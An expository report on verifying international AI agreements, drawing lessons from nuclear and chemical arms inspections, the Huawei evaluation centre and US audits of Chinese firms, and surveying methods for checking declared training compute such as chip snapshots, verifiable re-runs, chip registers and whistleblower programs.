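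The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it slightly harder for a state to refuse inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, sends each state a list of inspectors, and any inspector the state does not object to within 30 days counts as accepted. A state can object to an inspector later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team, so it cannot wait to see who is coming before it objects.

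The convention also lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating. No citizen of either state may be on the inspection team. The accusing state may ask to send an observer, and the accused state may refuse, but the refusal goes into the final report. It's hard to say how well this works, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

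Iran has used its right to refuse IAEA inspectors several times. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors. The agency said it still had enough inspectors to do the work. In 2010 Iran barred two more, whom it accused of false reporting, and the agency stood by them. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent for several inspectors at once. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts in uranium enrichment. He accepted that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the step, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented.

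The 2023 refusals did more damage than the much larger number in 2007 because the inspectors refused were experts in enrichment. The agreement requires the agency to propose a replacement, but a replacement may know much less about the subject. An honest state that feared spies would also object to particular people, so the refusals alone do not prove that Iran had something to hide. The agency could better tell the two motives apart if a refusal took effect only once a replacement with the same expertise was ready. A state that wanted less competent inspectors would then gain nothing by refusing, while one worried about a spy would lose little by waiting.

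This problem would be worse in AI, which has so few specialists. Suppose an inspection body has ten people, of whom only three can reconstruct how much compute a developer used for reinforcement learning. A developer allowed to refuse any three inspectors could remove those three, leaving seven who seem well qualified but can't do that work.

### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

The British government wanted to limit the risk from Huawei's equipment in the country's telephone networks. Under an arrangement with the government, the Chinese company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010. Engineers there searched Huawei's products for security flaws. Huawei owned the laboratory and agreed its budget.

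On the face of it, this was the audited party checking itself. But the state held most of the controls that usually make payment dangerous, as the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) sets out:

- The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the oversight board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the telephone companies.
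- The NCSC approved the yearly program and claimed the sole right to decide which products the laboratory examined.
- The laboratory's staff, 39 of them at the end of 2020, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.
- Huawei delegated control of money, hiring and purchasing to the laboratory's managing director by a signed letter.
- Ernst & Young, which GCHQ had chosen, checked every year whether the laboratory could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. It did not assess the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself.

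The audit for 2020 shows that Huawei still had some control over its own inspection. It was late with six of the nine hardware deliveries the laboratory had requested, and its letter of authority lapsed in December before it issued a new one. A contractual matter had also limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. The board concluded that the late hardware had done no harm and that the laboratory remained independent, but it insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice.

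The laboratory completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telephone companies, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were basic mistakes, and some that the laboratory had reported in earlier versions were still there. The oversight board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board described as a budget for activities not yet specified. Every member of the board, including Huawei's, agreed to the report.

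So an auditor paid by its client can still report bad news. In the earlier inequality, the laboratory's staff had little future business to lose, because the state had considerable influence over who worked there and what they examined. Huawei also needed the government's goodwill to keep selling in Britain. These safeguards all operated together, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. No outside team published a repeat of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many flaws the laboratory missed.

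### Was it the same code?

A more basic difficulty was that the laboratory's engineers read the source code Huawei sent them, which is the human-readable text that programmers write. The equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a build process produces from source code. If Huawei had built the binary in British networks from different source code, even a flawless inspection would have missed the differences.

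To rule this out, the laboratory tried to build each product from the source code and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. The two files could differ, but someone had to be able to explain every difference. By early 2019 the board could report success with only one product, a broadband device, and no British company could use that version in its network. The laboratory was still checking three others.

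Most of the trouble came from Huawei's own disorganization. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, components with the same version number differed, and some tools could produce different output from the same input. British officials had first asked for better record-keeping in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei rejected a critical report from the laboratory. The board concluded that it could not be confident that the code its engineers had read was the code running in British networks.

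By the end of 2020, ten years after the laboratory opened, Huawei had provided eight builds that the NCSC could match to their source code, and had promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products in Britain. The NCSC did not believe that the defects it had found were the work of the Chinese state. But the same disorder would help a company that wanted to hide a back door, and without clean records an inspector cannot easily tell carelessness from concealment. AI evaluators face a similar question about whether the model they tested is the one the public uses.

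American policy reduced the laboratory's role more than the laboratory's own findings did. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business, including the laboratory, on a trade blacklist, which cut the laboratory's productivity. Huawei and the NCSC had to move the laboratory into a separate company to keep it going. In July 2020, after further American restrictions, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some new products and advised telephone companies to stop buying them. The British government announced at the same time that companies would have to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

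### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor that the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, can inspect. For more than a decade, the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong obstructed those inspections. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which the United States would ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years running. According to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, about 200 companies, worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, were at risk.

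In August 2022 the two sides reached an agreement. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three conditions. The PCAOB would choose which audit firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete files and keep the information they needed. They could also question anyone who had worked on the audits.

The two governments described the agreement differently. The Chinese securities regulator said that the sides would communicate and coordinate in advance to plan inspections. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) noted that this seemed to give Chinese officials more say. The governments did not publish the text, so outsiders could not check it against the two descriptions, and the law firm Davis Polk had to rely on the governments' summaries. In *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and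 Issues for Congress*, the Congressional Research Service suspected that China might still resist inspections of certain firms or limit what the inspectors learned about the companies behind the audits.

The regulator therefore tested the agreement before declaring itself satisfied. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It chose eight audits in all, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously refused to show. It added some of the eight as it learned more, including one after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. It asked for the documents in two batches, halfway through the visit and at the end, so that it would find out early if the authorities were holding anything back. The authorities handed over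 both batches on time, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

This was a good test because the other side was most likely to withhold files it had withheld before. Full access would have meant much less if the inspectors had chosen eight ordinary companies.

The agreement provided a "view only" procedure for some sensitive information, such as personal data. Inspectors could read this material unredacted, but there were restrictions on taking it away. The American inspectors also chose which witnesses to question and gave their names to the Chinese regulator, which arranged for them to appear. This gave the inspectors access to everyone they had asked for, but it also let the Chinese authorities know in advance whom they would question.

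Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems* reports that the inspectors found too little evidence behind the auditor's work in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. These findings show that the inspectors saw enough to make specific criticisms. But eight audits, several of them chosen because they were sensitive, are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general, and the regulator said that the preliminary findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

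The regulator credits the trading ban for its access. It had an interest in praising the law that gave it this power, but the timing supports its claim, because earlier arrangements had not produced full inspections. The agreement was still working in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai. He was the first head of the regulator to visit the mainland for this purpose, according to *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet Caixin. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was by then scrutinizing the agreement again.

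### What carries over to AI

Letting the inspecting side choose which sites to visit is the practice that carries over most easily. Suppose a state declares 60 data centres and is hiding something at four of them, and its rival may visit ten a year. If the rival chooses at random and every visit to one of those four exposes the problem, it has a 53 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year. If the host chooses, the chance is close to zero. The rival can improve its chances by adding the data centres the host least wants it to see, as the American audit inspectors did with the state-owned companies.

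Limited access also carries over to AI, but less completely. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre without seeing what the chips were computing, much as arms inspectors counted warheads under covers. A view-only room would also stop them from copying a model's weights, since nobody can memorize billions of numbers. It would do less to protect a new training method, which an expert might understand from a page of code and remember.

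Rival states probably have to let each other refuse particular inspectors, because few would admit any inspectors otherwise. The treaties and audits suggest two ways to discourage refusals. One is to put each refusal on the public record and not let it remove anyone from an inspection already under way. The other is to take away something the refusing side values. The threat to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges worked because those companies wanted American investors and China had no equal threat. The government of a large market could likewise refuse to admit a foreign developer's models without an inspection. Between two AI powers of similar strength, the only penalty may be the other side's withdrawal, and that prospect did not keep Russia in New START.

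Sanctions unrelated to the inspectors' findings also disrupted both New START and the Huawei laboratory. An AI agreement could exempt inspectors' visas, flights and equipment from future sanctions, which would at least remove an excuse for stopping inspections.

The treaties are a poorer model for finding what a developer has not declared. A missile is a large object, and once inspectors had watched one being destroyed, the country had to build another in a factory to replace it. Inspectors can count AI chips too, though chips are much smaller than missiles and easier to scatter among ordinary buildings. A training run is harder to find, because a developer can stop it within minutes of hearing that inspectors have landed, send the weights to another country over a cable and start again there. Even if inspectors watch the developer delete a copy of the model, they don't know how many copies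 are left.

Short-notice inspections, which worked for missile bases, would catch far less in a data centre. An inspector who arrived a day after giving notice might find the right number of chips doing legitimate work. To learn what those chips did last month, she would need records that the developer could not have altered before she arrived.

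## Verifying how much compute a training run used

An inspector who reaches a data centre after a training run has ended must check whether the developer reported that run's compute correctly and whether it carried out another large run without declaring it. Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared runs in two, because a developer can hide one in a data centre the inspector knows about or in one she doesn't. A developer could also exceed a limit by slightly understating a declared run and hiding a little more computing elsewhere, even if neither would break the limit alone. To prevent this, they suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the real limit.

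### Calculating a declared run twice

One estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter (each number in the weights), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 x active parameters x training tokens.

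Only active parameters count because many large models use just a part of their weights for each token.

The other estimate counts machines:

training compute ≈ chips x seconds x peak speed x utilization.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilization (the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice) at 20 to 60 percent for language models.

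The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to make both estimates. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the token estimate is 6 x 37 billion x 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.79 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 10^10 seconds. If an H800 has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have done at most about 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates match if utilization was 33 percent, which is well within the usual range.

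An auditor who didn't know the utilization could estimate anywhere from 2 to 6 x 10^24 FLOP from the hardware. With 8-bit numbers the peak speed is twice as high, so the range becomes 4 to 12 x 10^24. An auditor friendly to the developer would assume 16-bit numbers and 20 percent utilization, while a hostile one would assume 8-bit numbers and 60 percent and get a figure six times as high from the same chip-hours. The difference could matter in the European Union, whose AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose a systemic risk, because only the higher estimate exceeds that threshold. The developer should therefore have to hand over its records of utilization and number formats, so that auditors don't have to assume them.

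Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The token formula is rough but works well for ordinary training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 x 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation.

Agreement between the estimates shows that the developer's figures are consistent. This check helps catch careless mistakes but offers little protection against fraud, because the developer supplies all of the figures. If DeepSeek had declared half as many tokens and half as many chip-hours, both estimates would have fallen to 1.6 x 10^24 and still agreed.

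### Records the developer does not keep

To catch a false declaration like that, an auditor needs a record from someone other than the developer. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so its declared hours amount to about 57 days of continuous use. If it had declared half as many hours, the electricity supplier's records would have shown the cluster running at full power for about a month longer than declared.

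Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record usage for billing. Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because customers also use rented chips for other work. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, so that no single company's records cover all of it. If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group, the records are hardly independent evidence. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would often need another government's help to get the records.

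A regulator can also estimate how much compute a training run used from how well the model performs. More training compute generally makes a model better, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute may have used more than its developer declared. But a more efficient training method could produce the same result. Erben and colleagues give DeepSeek's models as an example of such efficiency gains, so this test could easily have cast doubt on an honest declaration. Unusually good performance is a reason to start an audit, but a hostile auditor should not be able to treat it as a finding.

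### Computing that falls outside the figure

An accurate figure can still leave out much of the computing that made a model good, because the rules for counting are unsettled.

Erben and colleagues would leave out failed and experimental runs, because these improve the developer's knowledge without changing the finished model's weights. A rival state might reasonably want to know about them anyway. A developer might also describe a successful run as a failed one and keep the weights.

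The token formula can badly undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model makes ten equally long attempts and learns from only one, it uses 20 operations per parameter on generating for every 6 on learning. Applying the formula only to the tokens the model learns from would miss more than three quarters of the compute. The hardware estimate would include all of it, but couldn't separate the reinforcement learning from anything else the chips were doing.

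In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 400 billion, over 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes 8 x 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train it.

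Erben and colleagues would not count synthetic data, which is training text that another model has written, because the developer can reuse it for other models. This gives developers a reason to save a teacher model's answers as a data set and call them synthetic data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward the total. Two honest auditors could therefore agree on every measurement and still report totals that differ by a factor of several. To avoid this, the parties have to write the counting rules before anyone measures.

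### Snapshots from the chips

The best-known proposal for checking a run more directly is by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). His starting point is that each chip in a training run holds a slice of the model's weights, and that those numbers are the result of everything the developer has done in the run so far. Even a slice contains millions of numbers, so nobody would arrive at the same ones by accident. The scheme works like this:

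1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the slice of weights to the developer's storage and records a hash of it. The timing has to be random, or the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints (full copies of the weights). It commits to these files by giving the auditor their hashes.
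3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes of the snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The auditor picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and sees whether she ends up close to the second checkpoint.
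6. If the transcript passes, the auditor uses it to calculate the compute and check any other rules.

The auditor repeats only a sample of the training because a full repeat would use as much compute as the original run. The developer does not have to show her the raw data if the re-runs take place on machines that both sides trust, but the two sides then have to agree on whose machines to use.

Snapshots make it much harder for a developer to declare a training run shorter than it was. Suppose a developer trains for twice as long as it declares, and hides all the extra training between two neighboring checkpoints. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, only one of them is false, and an auditor who repeats 300 at random has a 3 percent chance of picking it. But each random snapshot from the chips has a 50 percent chance of coming from the hidden training. If inspectors collect ten, the chance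 that they all miss the hidden training is less than one in a thousand, and the developer would have no honest transcript to explain any snapshot that came from it.

A developer might also present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short published seed. He also suggests committing to the data and settings before training begins, when the developer can't know what the snapshots will contain. Committing to the data in advance does not suit reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

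The scheme's main weakness is that a developer may be able to forge a transcript. Earlier methods were meant to prove who owned a model, and researchers later found ways to fool them. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training run. He left the search for a provably secure method to others. A 2023 procedure by Choi and colleagues resists several known forgeries, but it does not cover reinforcement learning, and it assumes that a model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well.

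The firmware is another weakness, because the developer has the chips and can take its time attacking them. Shavit relies on inspectors to find the physical damage that most such attacks would leave. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough even with inspections, and they give equal weight to separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a scratched casing is evidence of an attack. The developer's own inspector might dismiss the scratch while a rival's calls it sabotage, so both should examine the chip before either writes a report. Shavit suggests doing this at a neutral site, which also keeps the rival's inspectors out of the data centre.

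### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the items is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one false item is

1 - (1 - f)^n.

With f at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. A smaller share is much harder to detect. If only one chip in a thousand was involved in the violation, 300 checks would find at least one such chip 26 percent of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

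The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false item. If it does so with probability d, the chance of finding a violation becomes 1 - (1 - fd)^n. With d at 50 percent, the 300 checks find a violation 78 percent of the time. If the developer has a forgery that always defeats the test, d is zero and no number of checks will expose it.

Shavit applied similar reasoning to chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of them and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The table shows how many chips inspectors would need to examine for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

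| Size of the forbidden run | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3 x 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. The detection guarantee covers only runs that use at least twice the compute limit, because a snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a legal run. Inspectors who want to catch every run over the limit can set their threshold at half the limit.

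Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A government could still make companies split a forbidden run among themselves. If ten companies own 100,000 chips each and each use 100 of them for the run, checking 300 chips at one company has only a 26 percent chance of detecting it, while checking 300 at each of the ten has a 95 percent chance. For this reason, Shavit would treat all the companies as a single owner.

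None of this works if one side controls which chips are sampled. An auditor loyal to the developer could tell it in advance which chips to clean up, or choose harmless ones, and a rival's auditor could keep choosing the same laboratory to learn its secrets. To prevent both, each side can commit to a secret number and reveal it only after both commitments are public. The sum of the two numbers determines the sample, so neither side can predict it.

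### When an honest re-run does not match

Re-running training on a different type of chip rarely gives exactly the same weights, even if nobody has cheated. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among thousands of units working in parallel, and different types of chip divide them differently. The small discrepancies grow over a long training run.

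An auditor can allow for this by accepting any result within a set tolerance. A wide tolerance makes forgery easier, but honest developers will fail the check if it is too narrow. A partisan auditor who was allowed to set the tolerance could therefore bias the outcome without falsifying anything.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to do without the tolerance. The developer trains with more digits than it needs and rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the discrepancies. Some remain when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, because one chip may round it up and another down. The developer records which way it rounded in those cases, and the auditor copies its choices, so both get identical weights.

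If repeating a training run reproduces exactly the same weights, the two sides can settle a dispute with little computation by comparing hashes. The auditor repeats the run and saves checkpoints at the same points as the developer. If the final weights differ, they compare hashes at the middle checkpoint, then halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the segment where the runs first diverged. A judge then has to repeat only that segment, and can penalize the developer for a false record or the auditor for a false alarm. The method is called "optimistic" because these steps happen only if someone suspects a problem.

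This suits an audit between opponents unusually well, because a rival's auditor who made an accusation would have to show exactly where the fault lay. Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 300 times as many active parameters. Training with more digits is also slow. According to Erben and colleagues, chips typically do half as many operations per second each time the number of digits doubles, and developers have been moving toward fewer digits to save money.

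In this method, the auditor also repeats the entire run, which would be far too expensive for a frontier model. She could use the rounding records to repeat only sampled segments, as in Shavit's method, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test that. Using the same type of chip as the developer would also help, because software settings can make results repeatable on a single type, though they slow the computation. Even a perfect match would not show what the developer's other chips were doing.

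### Finding the chips

Inspectors need to know how many AI chips a developer has before they can rule out a hidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread a training run over many small sites that are hard to spot, but few factories make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips efficient enough for AI training. Inspectors could record each factory's output and register who receives each chip, then visit randomly chosen owners to check that they still have their chips.

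The register would have to be very accurate. Nvidia was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. If 1 percent of those went missing, the 15,000 untracked chips could do about 5 x 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Chips sold before the register existed are a bigger gap, because governments may not be able to locate all of them.

The country where the chips are made is the obvious choice to supply the factory inspectors, but it could leave deliveries to its own developers off the register. A rival country could report broken chips as missing. Separate records from the factory and the buyers would make both distortions harder.

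Searching for undeclared data centres can supplement the register. If each of the 15,000 missing chips needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, together they use more than 22 megawatts, which may be visible in electricity records or infrared satellite images. Spread over ten buildings, they would use about 2 megawatts in each and be much easier to overlook. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, since a state could put a data centre underground or even under water. However, building there would take more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

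Cloud companies can also help by identifying customers who rent large numbers of chips, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. It also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The 15,000 missing chips would have been far below that threshold.

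### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer can also hide a training run in a data centre that inspectors visit every month, because counting the chips does not show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to address this. The developer declares all the work its chips did, the auditor verifies a sample, and the declared work must account for roughly all the computing the chips could have done.

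A data centre with 20,000 H100s provides 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the auditor's measurements are uncertain by 5 percent, 2.16 million chip-hours could go unnoticed. At 40 percent utilization, that is 3.1 x 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a hidden run that would fill most of a large data centre, but it could miss one large enough to have been near the frontier a couple of years ago.

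A developer could cheat by overstating how long the declared work took. If it declares a utilization of 25 percent but really achieves 40 percent, it needs only 62.5 percent of the declared time and has 16.2 million chip-hours to spare, enough for more than 2 x 10^25 FLOP. Power meters could expose this, since the chips would use more electricity than the declared work needs. But to be sure, the auditor has to know how efficiently the developer could have done the work, and Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved research problem. An honest developer with badly written software would look much the same as a cheat. The developer's auditor would find the inefficiency plausible and the rival's would not, so the two should agree on how to estimate efficiency before they see the meter readings.

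*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physically restricting chips so that inspectors have less to check. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow ones to everything else could therefore serve customers efficiently, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check cables and switches instead of every calculation, though the developer could no longer move those chips to training when it needed them.

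### People who know

A large hidden training run needs engineers, technicians and managers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 100 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. A state can lower the chance further by picking loyal people and watching them closely.

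Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make each person more likely to speak up. Employees could see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, because someone who worked on an undeclared run may not know it was undeclared. They could also meet inspectors regularly and in person, which makes it harder to identify who talked. Rewards and anonymous reporting channels would help too. Inspectors can also interview staff who have not come forward and check their answers for inconsistencies, using a list of permitted questions to protect trade secrets.

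Interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's judgment. An inspector from the developer's own government might avoid awkward follow-up questions, and one from a rival state might mistake nervousness for guilt or try to recruit a spy. Baker and colleagues mention a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. Whistleblowers need a reporting channel that their own government doesn't control, at least when that government may have ordered the training run.

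### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues organize most of these methods into six layers. They define a layer as a set of methods that could cover both declared and undeclared computing on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The table adds how a partisan auditor might misuse each layer.

| Layer | Main weakness | What a partisan auditor could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Skilled attackers can probably break present versions | Whether a known flaw makes the logs worthless |
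| Devices that record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Where to place the devices, and what to copy from them |
| Power meters and other sensors, with sampled re-runs | Wide margins of error, and forged transcripts | The efficiency she assumes |
| Whistleblower programs | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Which reports to pursue |
| Staff interviews | People can lie convincingly | How to read an evasive answer |
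| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check it | Which findings to share |

This is an early working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It describes the layers as largely independent, which seems optimistic for the three that depend on people. A training run known only to ten carefully chosen people would probably escape both whistleblower programs and interviews, and might escape intelligence agencies too.

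Baker and colleagues say that the layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. They expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Most of the open problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly estimates that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. Its near-term outlook is more hopeful. It says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments were willing to grant access.

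Erben and colleagues consider checks by a regulator rather than a rival state, and recommend less ambitious measures: two compute estimates for every declared run, a closer look at models that perform suspiciously well, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The AI Act already lets European regulators demand the documents needed for the estimates, and existing EU law protects whistleblowers. It is unclear whether the Act lets regulators obtain cloud companies' records or make those companies identify their customers. Erben and colleagues do not expect comprehensive checks to be feasible without new laws or international agreements.

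A European regulator could begin with a developer's own documents and the threat of a penalty for lying. Two rival states would want to re-run samples of the training, which would require computers that the developer trusts not to leak its secrets and the rival state trusts to give correct results.

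## Measuring equipment and proofs that rivals can both accept

Weapons inspectors faced the same difficulty long before AI, when they wanted to use a radiation detector to check whether a nuclear warhead was genuine. The readings could also reveal the warhead's design. The host (the country that owned the warhead) feared that a detector brought by the inspectors would record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors feared that a detector supplied by the host would be rigged to identify any metal box as a warhead.

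### Certification and authentication

Arms-control engineers use "certification" for the host's check that the equipment gives away nothing secret, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that it measures correctly and that nobody has altered it. The two checks interfere with each other because whoever handles the device last could change it. A host that opens the inspector's detector to look for a transmitter could also rig the detector, so the inspector will want to examine it again.

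MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe a way to satisfy both sides:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random to use on the warhead, and one or more to take home.
4. Her engineers examine the copies she took home.
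5. Both sides test the copy she chose for the visit, and then she uses it. The spares stay under a joint seal.

A device that has measured a real warhead may still hold the readings, so the host will not let it leave, and the inspector needs a second copy to take apart. She chooses the copies at random, so the host can't know which one she will take apart, and that copy is evidence about the one she used. If the host makes ten copies and rigs five, there is a 28 percent chance that she uses a rigged copy and dismantles an honest one. Rigging more or fewer would lower that chance. If she dismantles four copies, the host's best chance of cheating undetected falls to 11 percent. These figures assume that her engineers would recognize any rigged copy they took apart.

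Certifying a device is of little use if it displays its raw readings. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed computer that analyzes the readings and shows only a green or red light. A single result reveals very little, but an inspector who could set the threshold might repeat the measurement with different thresholds. With ten measurements that each halved the possible range, she could work out the mass of plutonium to within a thousandth of the original range. Both sides therefore have to agree on the thresholds and the number of measurements in advance.

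*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a barrier that the two sides build together. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret readings, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each side brings its own unit to receive the result. The host doesn't have to worry about a transmitter in the inspector's hardware, but the inspector still has to make sure that the host's hardware runs her firmware faithfully. American expert groups began meeting on these questions in 1999 and 2000, but according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, giving both sides the same level of assurance is still a challenge.

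Researchers at Princeton found a way to avoid collecting the secret. Their method compares a warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose the host knows that a genuine warhead will add 300 counts to a certain detector. It secretly loads the detector with 700 counts beforehand. If both warheads are genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 on that detector and on every other, so she learns only that they match. The host could load false numbers to suit a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use with each warhead. A fake then has a 50 percent chance of passing once and about a 3 percent chance of passing five times.

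This is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. R&D World reports on a later version, CONFIDANTE, in which the inspector measures in real time and nobody has to load secrets into the instrument.

### Cameras in the air and a mock warhead

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. It limited sensor resolution to 30 centimeters for ordinary cameras, 50 centimeters for infrared and 3 meters for radar. That is enough to recognize a tank but not to study its equipment closely. The sensors had to be types that every member could buy.

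Members of the Open Skies Treaty jointly certified each aircraft and its sensors, using flights over test patterns on the ground. The treaty limited how much detail a camera could capture, and cameras capture more from lower altitudes. If a camera could make out 30 centimeters, the treaty's limit, from 1,500 meters up, it could make out about 15 from 750, so the crew had to stay above 1,500. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight, put its own monitors on board and keep a copy of the images. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself, and the observing country would then inspect it.

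Open Skies limited how much detail its pictures could show, which made them safe enough to share without an information barrier. Some sensors in a data centre could work the same way. A power meter that reported an hourly average would show how busy the chips were, but would reveal much less about what they were computing than a meter that reported a thousand readings a second.

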